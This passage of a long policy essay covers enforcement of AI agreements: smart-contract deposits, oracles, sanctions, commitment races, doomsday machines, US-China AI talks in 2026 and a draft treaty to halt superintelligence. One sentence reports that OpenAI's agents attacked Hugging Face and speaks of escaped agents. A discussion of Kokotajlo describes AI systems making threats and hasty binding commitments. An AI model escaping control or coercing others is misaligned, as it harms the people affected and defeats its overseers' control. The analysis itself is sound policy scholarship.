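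| **Dispute** | Freezes the deposit of a developer accused of a breach for 30 days | A panel of five can overturn the report with three signatures |
| **Payout** | Sends the deposit to a research fund if the report stands, or returns both deposits after a year without a breach | Somebody has to run the fund |

In June, B trains a model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Two monitors sign a report on 1 July, and the program freezes B's deposit. B appeals, arguing that it trained two smaller models and merged them. Only two panel members accept this, so the program pays out the deposit on 31 July. A does not have to decide whether to punish B, and B cannot persuade A to waive the penalty.

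The money goes to a fund so that A has no financial reason to invent a breach. Holden and Malani suggest another way to keep a penalty out of both parties' hands. The program could send the money to randomly created accounts and publish their keys, so that anyone could take it.

The developers also have to decide what happens if no report arrives. If the program treated a missing report as compliance, B could shut the monitors out and cheat. If it treated a missing report as a breach, a broken connection might cost B $250 million. The program could instead keep both deposits frozen until the monitors reported, but then either developer could lock up the other's money by obstructing the monitors.

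### Facts, funds and rewritten ledgers

The program can read only what is on the ledger, so it needs an oracle, a source that reports events elsewhere. Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, considers whether states could do without a trusted person or organisation in this role. The political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg had proposed prediction markets, where people bet on events. However, somebody normally has to establish the outcome before a market can pay the winners. If the program treated the market price as the truth, traders could manipulate the price. Reinsberg also suggested internet-connected sensors, but these might fail or be hacked, and whoever ran them would become the trusted party.

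For the two developers, the oracle has to report whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement must specify which types of chip it covers, and that it can limit either the total number of operations or their speed. The developers also need a rule for merged models, or the panel will have to decide B's appeal by its own opinion. Even with clear definitions, the measurement may be uncertain. If monitors can measure a run only to within 6 percent, a reading of 9.6 × 10²⁵ would not show whether B exceeded the limit.

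Enforcing chips could send signed counts directly to the program, but anyone who obtained the chips' keys could forge a count. Human monitors also sign with keys. Lehmann warns that if the oracle's key is lost, nobody can report a breach, and that anyone who steals it can move the money.

People can also change the ledger. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a programming error in the DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts on Ethereum, and took about $50 million. The program had carried out its instructions as written, but most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that reversed the theft. A minority kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. Enough users acting together can therefore undo a supposedly irreversible payment, and they might do so again if a government lost billions of dollars through a faulty report.

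Parties often prefer a contract that someone can switch off. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023) studies such contracts, and an earlier draft noted that 12 of the 15 most popular financial systems run by smart contracts had "admin keys", which let their issuers switch them off. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (Raskin, 2017) distinguishes strong smart contracts from weak ones by how much harder they are to revoke or change. If A and B can cancel their contract by both signing, they can correct a mistake, but B can also offer A a share of its profits in return for agreeing to cancel.

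A smart contract can also seize only the assets it already holds. The program in the example could not stop B's training run or delete the model. A smart contract would not have saved Chad's oil account either, because the companies could still have stopped paying into it.

States would have to make their deposits in a digital currency. Lehmann calculates that a state with a tenth of Bitcoin's computing power would need about three and a half years to mine $4 billion in bitcoin. Buying the currency would be faster, but its value could collapse. To keep at least $225 million on deposit after a 60 percent fall, a developer would have to start with about $563 million. Tokens tied to the dollar are more stable, but the parties have to trust the company that issues them.

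Lehmann concludes that a smart treaty is essentially an escrow account on a blockchain, with several problems that ordinary escrow does not have. Its main advantage is putting the money outside any one state's jurisdiction. This could matter to two rivals who cannot find a third party, such as Algeria or the Bank of England, that they both trust.

### What economists think code adds

Holden and Malani see smart contracts as a remedy for hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's investment to demand better terms. In one American case, a company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 a season plus two cents for each salmon. Once it had taken them to Alaska, they refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. A court enforced the new terms, but an appeal court overturned the decision. Judges often can't tell whether a party has been held up or has agreed to a reasonable change.

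A smart contract could impose a penalty on any party that reopened the terms. If a court ordered the other party to refund the penalty, the program could raise the penalty by the same amount. But the penalty would also discourage honest changes. Holden and Malani therefore recommend locking the original terms only if the expected cost of hold-up exceeds that of inflexibility.

In the earlier example of monitoring equipment, hold-up could cost a developer $80 million, so a 25 percent chance of it would have an expected cost of $20 million. Suppose that being stuck with outdated terms would cost $100 million. Locking the terms would be worthwhile if the chance of this were 10 percent, for an expected cost of $10 million, but not if it were 50 percent, for an expected cost of $50 million. AI changes so quickly that 50 percent may be more realistic for an agreement lasting several years.

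Holden and Malani, who were consulting for a blockchain start-up when they wrote the paper, accept that the method fails if the parties lack the assets to pay the penalties. It could also punish innocent mistakes, such as accidentally sending a draft offer.

According to the Coase conjecture, a seller who can keep cutting its price will end up charging even keen customers a low price. Brzustowski and colleagues asked whether a contract written in code can help such a seller if the seller remains free to replace it in every period. One might expect a contract that the seller can drop at any time to make no difference.

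Suppose 80 percent of a company's customers value a program at $100 and the rest value it at $40. If the company could bind itself to charge $100, it would earn an average of $80 per customer. If it can change its price very often, it earns about $40. The method Brzustowski and colleagues use in their proof can raise this average to $50.

The company deploys a smart contract through which each customer privately reports what the program is worth to him. A customer who reports $100 has a five-sixths chance of buying it immediately for $55. Everyone else buys it on a randomly chosen later date and pays the amount he reported. The wait reduces the value of the later sale by 37.5 percent on average. A keen customer, who values the program at $100, can expect to gain five-sixths of $45, or $37.50, by reporting honestly. If he reports $40, as a casual customer would, he saves $60 later, which is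 also worth $37.50 today, so he has no reason to lie.

After the first sales, 40 percent of the remaining customers are keen, but the company does not know which ones. If it scraps the contract, the most it can earn from them is $40 each. Keeping the contract is also worth $40 each, which is 62.5 percent of their average reported value of $64, so the company gains nothing by scrapping it. If it could read the answers, it would immediately offer each customer the program at the value that customer had reported. Keen customers would foresee this and lie from the start.

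The contract therefore helps because the company would lose information by dropping it. An AI agreement might apply the same principle by pooling members' safety data in a system that only current members could query. A member that left would then lose access to the data even if nobody imposed a sanction. This would deter a member from leaving only if the data were worth more to it than what it could gain by racing.

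### Automatic response or judgement

Automatic sanctions are attractive when the main danger is that nobody will act on good evidence. But they punish innocent parties when the evidence is poor, so somebody needs to be able to stop them.

Suppose a developer would gain $180 million by cheating. Over the year, monitors raise an alarm about 90 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest developers. A panel is right in 90 percent of the cases it decides. The table uses the deposit formula from the previous section, with amounts in millions of dollars.

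| What follows an alarm | Cheat forfeits | Honest party forfeits | Deposit needed | Honest party's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate payout** | 90% | 10% | 225 | 22.5 |
| **Payout unless the panel overturns it** | 81% | 1% | 225 | 2.3 |
| **The same, but the panel deadlocks half the time** | 85.5% | 5.5% | 225 | 12.4 |
| **Payout only if the panel votes for it, with the same deadlocks** | 40.5% | 0.5% | 450 | 2.3 |

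An appeal that always produces a decision cuts the honest developer's loss by nine tenths without requiring a larger deposit. If the panel often deadlocks, making payout the default allows a deposit half as large but makes an honest developer's average loss more than five times as large. A panel with national vetoes would be a poor choice under either default. If the monitors wrongly accused 40 percent of honest developers, immediate payout would require a deposit of $360 million and cost an honest developer an average of $144 million.

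A cheat can use the time an appeal takes. The 30 days allowed in the snapback clause would be long enough for forty thousand of the chips described earlier to perform 10²⁶ operations. The parties could therefore make the first response immediate but reversible. An alarm might suspend a developer's licence for large training runs while the panel decided whether the developer should lose its deposit. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, keeping ten thousand chips idle for 30 days would cost $14.4 million. If the alarm proved false, a common fund could compensate the developer. A party that made an unfounded complaint could pay part of the compensation, which would discourage parties from using complaints to slow rivals.

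The response could also grow with the evidence. One alarm might lead to an inspection, a second to a freeze and a third to forfeiture. If the three tests were independent, with the same error rates as above, an honest developer would fail all three 0.1 percent of the time, while a cheat would fail them 73 percent of the time. But if the tests took place a month apart, the cheat would gain two months between the first alarm and the forfeiture.

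### Proposals for AI agreements

Most recent proposals for AI agreements leave punishment to a later decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions, with the option to escalate if these fail. Under the verification-based agreement that Aarne and Petrie describe, governments would decide how to respond after a breach, when they may be divided or afraid of making matters worse.

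*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this approach with one in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any of them could halt AI development by withholding its key. This goes further than snapback, because the chips would stop even if their owner refused to recognise the decision. It also goes further than a smart contract holding a deposit, because it stops the computing itself. But a state, like bloc C in the earlier example, could withhold its key to extract concessions. A state could also withhold it because it had misread the evidence.

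None of these proposals relies on a smart contract, but the two ideas could be combined. A program could renew the chips' licences each month unless the monitors reported a breach, so that no single state could stop the chips by refusing to sign. But if the program renewed licences when no report arrived, a cheat could avoid the sanction by silencing the monitors. If it withheld them instead, anyone who silenced the monitors could shut down every licensed data centre.

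## Devices used for threats, and races to commit first

The contract in the last section would take $250 million from a developer that broke a limit on training. With a small change, the same program could take the money if the developer accepted a limit. Rivals who read the code would see that asking this developer to slow down was hopeless, and one of them might give way instead. A developer can do much the same without new technology by signing non-cancellable contracts for computing power, which make pausing ruinously expensive and its refusal to pause credible.

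### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. The payoffs below, with A's first, come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| Chicken | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

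In the game of chicken, each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Two governments are in this position if both would rather accept strict limits on AI than have no agreement, but each wants the other to accept the stricter limits. The game has three equilibria. Only A dares in the first, and only B dares in the second. In the third, each dares with probability one sixth and has an expected payoff of about 2.67.

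If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B's best choice is to swerve, so A gets 5 and B gets 1. If both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash and get −9 each.

Suppose A thinks there is a probability *r* that B has already bound itself but the news has not reached A. Binding itself is then worth 5 − 14*r* to A. If A waits, it gets 1 if B is bound and, say, 2.67 if B is not, so binding is better when *r* is below 19 percent. But if A expects B to bind itself soon anyway, waiting is worth only 1, and binding is better whenever *r* is below 29 percent. Fear of coming second makes A accept a larger risk of a crash, and B can reason the same way.

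### The commitment races argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. The argument starts with agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, not about how a situation arose. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats, however unfair, unless doing so would invite many more.

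Among agents like these, the one that commits first can largely control those that commit later. The order depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, not on clock time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought much about the world or the other agents. They would all do better if everyone thought for longer, but an agent that waits may find that another has already committed.

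Hasty commitments can clash even if both sides mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead.

These rules can give different answers. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution chooses the division with the largest product of the two gains, which is 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could use, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to fight unless it gets 67, and B unless it gets 50, they fight because their demands add up to 117, even though each asked only for what it considers fair.

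One objection is that intelligent systems would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may make them act before they are wise enough to foresee it. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. But people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to make any threat credible.

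Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was big, and the argument fits today's governments and companies less well than it fits the agents it describes. Governments usually bind themselves slowly and in public, and they care about their reputations because they will deal with each other again. They would be more like those agents if they let software negotiate and make binding commitments within seconds.

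### Ways to avoid the race

One way out is to commit conditionally. A could bind itself to swerve if B does the same, and to dare otherwise. B would get 3 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, so it should accept. As with the programs that read each other, this requires B to see A's commitment before making its own. The offer also includes a threat to dare, so if B has already bound itself to dare, both get −9. A could make an exception for that case, but then B would have a reason to bind itself to dare first.

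B could also refuse to reward threats. If A knew that B would never swerve for a driver who had deliberately thrown out the wheel, A would gain nothing by throwing it out. B does not have to refuse every time. If B dared one time in six when A had bound itself, binding would be worth about 2.67 to A, less than the 3 it would get if both swerved. B would lose an average of 1.67 each time A tested this policy, but a crash would be far less likely than if B always refused. A still has to learn of the policy before binding itself, and the two sides have to agree on what counts as a threat, which the bargainers over computing power did not.

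*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed a simpler defence: superintelligent systems should not simulate the other side until after committing. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

The parties could also agree that commitments bind only after a delay, such as 30 days from publication, so that each can see the other's moves first. Two incompatible commitments would cancel each other. If A published a commitment to dare, B could cancel it by publishing the same one during the delay, so A would gain nothing by publishing first. But this rule would not stop A from binding itself in some other way, such as by signing the contracts for computing power.

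### Contracts that extract value

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies games in which players can deploy smart contracts before play begins. The game is drawn as a tree whose branches are the players' possible moves. A contract cuts off some of its owner's branches, and everyone can see which ones remain. The players then solve the smaller tree by working backward from the last move.

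In the opening game, a contract that only cut off B's option to race would give both players 3 instead of 1. But if the players can also make payments, B could write a contract that commits it to follow A's example only if A pays B 1.9. A would accept, because it would keep 1.1, compared with 1 without a deal. B would end up with 4.9 and take nearly all the gain from cooperating.

A contract can also leave the other player worse off than if no contracts existed. In one of Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's examples, the leader commits to choosing an infinitely bad outcome for both players unless the follower accepts an outcome that gives the leader 1 and the follower −1. The follower could ignore this threat if the leader were still free to choose, but the contract makes it credible, so the follower gives in.

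Giving the follower a contract too does not solve this, because the leader's contract can depend on the follower's and punish the follower for deploying one that withholds payment. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that in games where players see every earlier move, the leader can obtain any outcome the two could reach together, provided the leader can threaten the follower with something worse.

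They note that being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. This result depends on their model's assumption that contracts arrive in a fixed order, so it does not apply when players commit simultaneously, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

Players may also struggle to foresee where their contracts will lead. A player who faces 20 separate choices between two moves can keep both moves or rule out either one each time, which allows 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that finding the equilibrium with an unlimited number of contracts is in general computationally infeasible.

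In the model, contracts can carry out any move in the game. The owner of a real smart contract can still back down from a threat by giving up the deposit. The owner would not have that choice if a machine carried out the threat automatically.

### Doomsday machines

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device whose only purpose was to destroy all human life. A computer would trigger it if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. An enemy could not hope that American leaders would lose their nerve, because the leaders would have no decision left to make. Kahn used the idea to show that a deterrent must be controllable as well as frightening. He rejected the machine because a fault or a miscalculation could kill everyone.

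The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that some writers have compared to Kahn's machine. Its rockets carried radio transmitters that could send launch orders directly to missiles in their silos if other communications had failed. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which one of these rockets relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then took off for a target area in Kamchatka.

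Experts disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. According to Blair, the general staff would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the general staff, the system would produce a launch order, and a small team would perform only mechanical tasks. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but it lacked support among the leadership and never operated.

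*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) also contains contradictory accounts from former insiders. General Korobushin, once a senior officer in the Soviet missile forces, told Hines and colleagues in 1992 that an automatic system existed but was switched off except in a crisis. In 1993 the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told them that he had designed the automatic trigger, but that the military leadership had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Podvig's account is more convincing because Soviet documents support it, although he says no outsider knows how much freedom the staff of the reserve command post would have had.

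### Secrecy and false alarms

A secret device cannot deter an enemy. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 if its victim did not retaliate and lose 2 if it did. Attacking is worthwhile if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below one third. If the attacker believes the chance is 30 percent, it will attack even if a hidden device has raised the actual chance to 95 percent. The device adds to the destruction without preventing any. The Soviet documents that Podvig describes include a suggestion to notify the adversary when the automatic mode was switched on, presumably to solve this problem.

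Perimeter remained secret. "The scary part to me is that they built it and nobody knew," the journalist David Hoffman said, according to UPI's *U.S. unaware of Soviet 'doomsday machine'* (2009). But the system may have had another purpose. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), learned that the Soviets had also built it "to deter themselves". Only the Soviet leaders had to know about it for that purpose, because leaders who trusted that someone could retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch missiles at the first alarm.

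The Soviets had good reason to be wary of alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site used training data to demonstrate its computer to a visiting party official, and command centres up to the general staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. The army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to hit. A similar mistake followed in 1979, and in September 1983 a satellite system reported several American missiles that did not exist. A machine that retaliated on warning alone could have started a nuclear war three times in six years. Podvig thinks the danger in 1983 was smaller than most accounts suggest, because Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

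A doomsday machine that waits for explosions is much less likely to respond to a false alarm, but it still could. If the machine had a 0.1 percent chance of going off by mistake each year, the chance over 50 years would be about 5 percent. If an attack would be just as deadly as the machine, the machine would be worth having only if it reduced the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Most attacks would leave some survivors, so the reduction would have to be larger.

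An AI agreement could include a smaller machine of this kind, such as a system that destroyed a rival's deposited chips whenever sensors signaled a breach. A false alarm would do far less damage than a nuclear war, but the rival might treat the destruction as an attack and respond.

### Revealing secrets on conditions

Some researchers have looked for commitments that reduce the risk of conflict without giving either side a better weapon. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) addresses conflicts that arise because one side doesn't know how strong the other is.

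A and B are again dividing Fearon's $100 prize, and fighting would cost each of them $20. A would win a fight with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, so fighting is worth $60 to a strong A and $20 to a weak one. B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is strong. If B offers $60, A always accepts and B keeps $40. If B offers just over $20, only a weak A accepts, but B gets almost $56 on average. B therefore makes the low offer, and they fight whenever A is strong.

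If A is strong, it could open its bases to prove it. But suppose B could use what it saw to cut A's chance of winning to 0.5. Fighting would then be worth only $30 to A, and B would offer little more than that, so A would keep its strength secret. With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, A could commit to reveal its strength only if B's device was already bound to offer $65 to a strong A and $25 to a weak one. A would then do better than by fighting, whether it was strong or weak, and B's expected payoff would rise from $56 to $63.

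This assumes that A's device cannot misreport A's strength and that B cannot use the secret for anything else. Software might meet the second condition by processing the evidence, making the offer and then erasing the evidence, whereas a general who has toured a base can't forget it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that this approach may be impractical because it requires the parties to reveal their models' source code.

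### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Other researchers accept that bargaining will sometimes fail and try to limit the damage. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) call a change safe if it is a Pareto improvement however the parties would otherwise have played, so the parties don't have to agree on who would have won.

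Softening the crash in chicken could, alone, leave both drivers worse off. Suppose bumpers change the crash payoff from −9 to −2. In the random equilibrium, each driver would then dare 40 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. Crashes would become so much more common that each driver's expected payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider players who send representatives to bargain for them. The players can agree to limit the representatives' options and to give them goals that differ from the players' own. In the example, the owners could fit the bumpers but have their representatives treat a crash as though it still meant a loss of 9. The representatives would dare as often as before, and only the damage from a crash would change, so each owner would expect about 2.86.

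Sauerberg and Oesterheld use payments instead of altered goals. They add a third option for B, called Concede, which gives A 8 and B 0 whatever A does. B would never choose it in the ordinary game, because swerving is always better for B. The players agree to choose on paper first and then act according to the result.

| Choices on paper | What the players then do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Only A dares** | B concedes and A pays B 3 | 5, 3 |
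| **Only B dares** | B concedes and A pays B 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | B concedes and A pays B 4 | 4, 4 |
| **Both dare** | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same as before, and each player should still dare one time in six in the random equilibrium. But no outcome is worse for either player than in ordinary chicken, and most are better. A driver can therefore sign whether they are sure of winning or expect to lose.

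The method assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same incentives in the same way. It also needs a binding agreement to carry out whatever follows from the choices on paper, including the crash. Two governments might each doubt that the other would go through with a damaging conflict after a coin toss. If neither would, daring on paper would become safer and more common. Many disputes also have no wasted value to share out, like the 8 from conceding. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that selling an outsider a financial contract tied to the result can make such improvements possible in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed.

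*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes programs that renegotiate when their demands conflict. If each side's program demands 60 percent of the same thing, for example, the programs replace the fight with an outcome that both sides prefer. But a side that expects this better outcome may demand more in the first place, so the programs have to preserve enough of the original risk to discourage this.

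### Favouring promises over threats

A state or firm commits to a promise by giving up an option that would hurt the other side, and to a threat by giving up the option of sparing it. Devices that can only stop their owner's work are therefore better suited to promises. A lock on A's chips can keep A from starting a forbidden training run, but it can't be used to attack B. But if B holds the key, B can use it to extract concessions from A. Bloc C could likewise extract concessions by refusing to sign new rules for everyone's chips.

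If a commitment takes effect only when both A and B sign it, A cannot use it to leave B worse off than it would be with no agreement, because B will refuse to sign. But A can still demand nearly all the gains, as B did with its contract in the opening game. Two signatories can also combine against a third party that has no say in the agreement.

One-sided demands are harder to write into an agreement whose terms apply equally to both parties. In a game of chicken, for example, a contract that requires both players to swerve cannot also give one of them a payoff of 5. But the same terms can affect unequal parties differently. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations restrains a developer that is ready to start one, but not a rival that is two years away from being ready. The leader may call the ban an attempt to slow it down, and the rival may say that any looser limit would let the leader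 dominate.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that AI systems able to read each other's code could verify cooperative commitments, but that aggressive ones would become more credible too. A delay before commitments take effect hinders aggressive commitments more than cooperative ones. A promise to limit training loses little by starting a month late, whereas a party racing to commit first loses its head start. But a state that fears a surprise attack can't wait a month for its deterrent to work.

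All these features depend on comparing an agreement with what would happen without one, and a party can make that alternative worse before negotiations begin. Suppose a state announces that it will attack any data centre that trains a model above a certain size, then offers to withdraw the threat as part of a treaty. Its rival may sign willingly because the treaty is better than an attack, even if it is worse than the situation before the announcement. The first state may sincerely regard the announcement as a warning of what it would do in self-defence. Joint signatures and equal terms cannot show whether it was a threat or a warning, because both sides would sign the same treaty in either case.

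## What an AI agreement between the United States and China would need

As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. After Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen in November, American officials announced an understanding that people should stay involved in military decisions. Neither government gives up much by keeping these promises or faces a stated penalty for breaking them.

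### The promises of 2026

The White House announced the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House reported there that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" throughout *Urgent* (2026), its bulletin on the same decisions.

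US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, but Stan points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

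In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. If escaped agents instead entered a Chinese network, a quick warning through the channel could keep China from mistaking the accident for an attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same warning. Suppose half of all such intrusions are accidents, every accident leads to a warning, and half of the deliberate attackers send a false one. A warning would then raise the probability that an intrusion was an accident only from 50 to 67 percent. Technical records of what the agents did would be more convincing, though they might reveal secrets.

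A government would break this promise by staying silent. The other side would know only by discovering the incident itself, and the silent government could still say that the incident had not seemed serious. The channel can still be useful, because neither country wants a conflict to start by accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue for regular contact before it is urgently needed. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

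The November understanding on military decisions is vaguer still. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke of "major military actions". Only the first version clearly covers a drone choosing a target. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

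An outsider could hardly detect a breach, because any record of whether an officer weighed a decision for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds would be inside a military command system. Both governments may well keep the promise, since each has its own reasons not to lose control of its forces. Their compliance would therefore not show that either could keep a more demanding promise.

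### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed draft of a real limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, published it in November 2025 and have since revised it. The institute's researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people went on using existing AI.

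The draft sets two compute thresholds. Developers need no permission for a training run below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor the run. Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. The table shows how long it takes to reach each threshold on chips that sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in earlier examples.

| Threshold | Rule above it | Time on 100 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
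|---|---|---|---|
| **10²² operations** | Approval and monitoring | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| **10²⁴ operations** | Ban | 116 days | 28 hours |

Scher and colleagues use estimates that put training at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so these limits would have banned both. A treaty that demanded this much would be a deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, so it would need strong enforcement.

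The terms of company policies such as Anthropic's depend on judgments about capability. A numerical threshold avoids this weakness because both governments can apply the same number. But a fixed threshold becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues expect such progress even before the agreement takes effect, and would let the parties change the thresholds later.

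**Finding and gathering the chips.** Governments would look for existing AI chips using supply records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and intelligence agencies. They would gather the chips in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. This addresses each side's fear that the other has a secret stock. But the AI Futures Project forecasts that about 300,000 chips would still be missing, enough for 3,000 clusters of 100 chips, and each cluster could reach the upper threshold in under four months.

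Gathering the chips is also risky for the country that goes first. If it moves its chips into monitored buildings while its rival delays, it is like a side that disarms first after a civil war. The draft includes a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages, which would help if each stage were small enough that neither side lost much when the other stopped. Even once both countries have gathered their chips, a rival that knows where the chips are can more easily seize or destroy them, which makes a breach easier to punish but also makes a surprise attack more tempting.

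Monitors would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. In a declared data centre with ten thousand chips, a developer could finish a forbidden training run in little more than a day, so monthly visits would be almost useless. The parties would need continuous monitoring devices, such as the network taps and power sensors researchers are now testing.

Constant monitoring faces the same conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Scher and colleagues admit that verification might leak sensitive information. They would support separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance, so that neither government would have to rely on an international inspector. But this would bring each country's agencies closest to the other's secrets, and those agencies have the most use for them.

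The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, better methods would gradually make permitted training runs dangerous. But the ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to check, because a researcher can have an idea at home and write it down on one page, without the chips and electricity that a training run needs. Scher and colleagues rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, and none of these works well where staff are loyal to a secret project or afraid to speak.

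Existing AI models create another gap, because they can already do much of the work of AI research and the treaty would let people keep using them. A government could use thousands of copies of a legal model to search for better training methods. Power meters could not distinguish this from ordinary use, so monitors would have to know what users were asking the models to do.

**Deciding and punishing.** An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the rules can keep up with the technology. But if the two members had to agree on everything, either could block a finding against itself. A rule like the Iran deal's snapback clause would remove that veto by starting the penalty unless both members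 agreed to stop it. It would also let either member punish the other on weak evidence.

Neither government's public position fits such a council well. Xinhua reported that in September the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, though it was also willing to keep talking directly to the United States. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed dialogue but rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. A council of two would give the United Nations a smaller role than China wants, and Kratsios would probably object to a council with power over American data centres.

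The coalition could put pressure on countries outside the agreement through sanctions, visa bans and controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. If these measures failed, it would disrupt dangerous projects. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before somebody else did. They also propose rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

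The same penalties would have less effect between the two leading members. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, and it tightened the rules again in the week of the Shenzhen summit, including those for Chinese customers who rent chips in other countries. A sanction already in force cannot deter a new breach. The United States could lift some controls when China complied and threaten to restore them after a breach, but this would work only if China wanted the chips. Bessent has said China is ordering few of the H200 chips it is already allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne.

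### Would the leading country sign?

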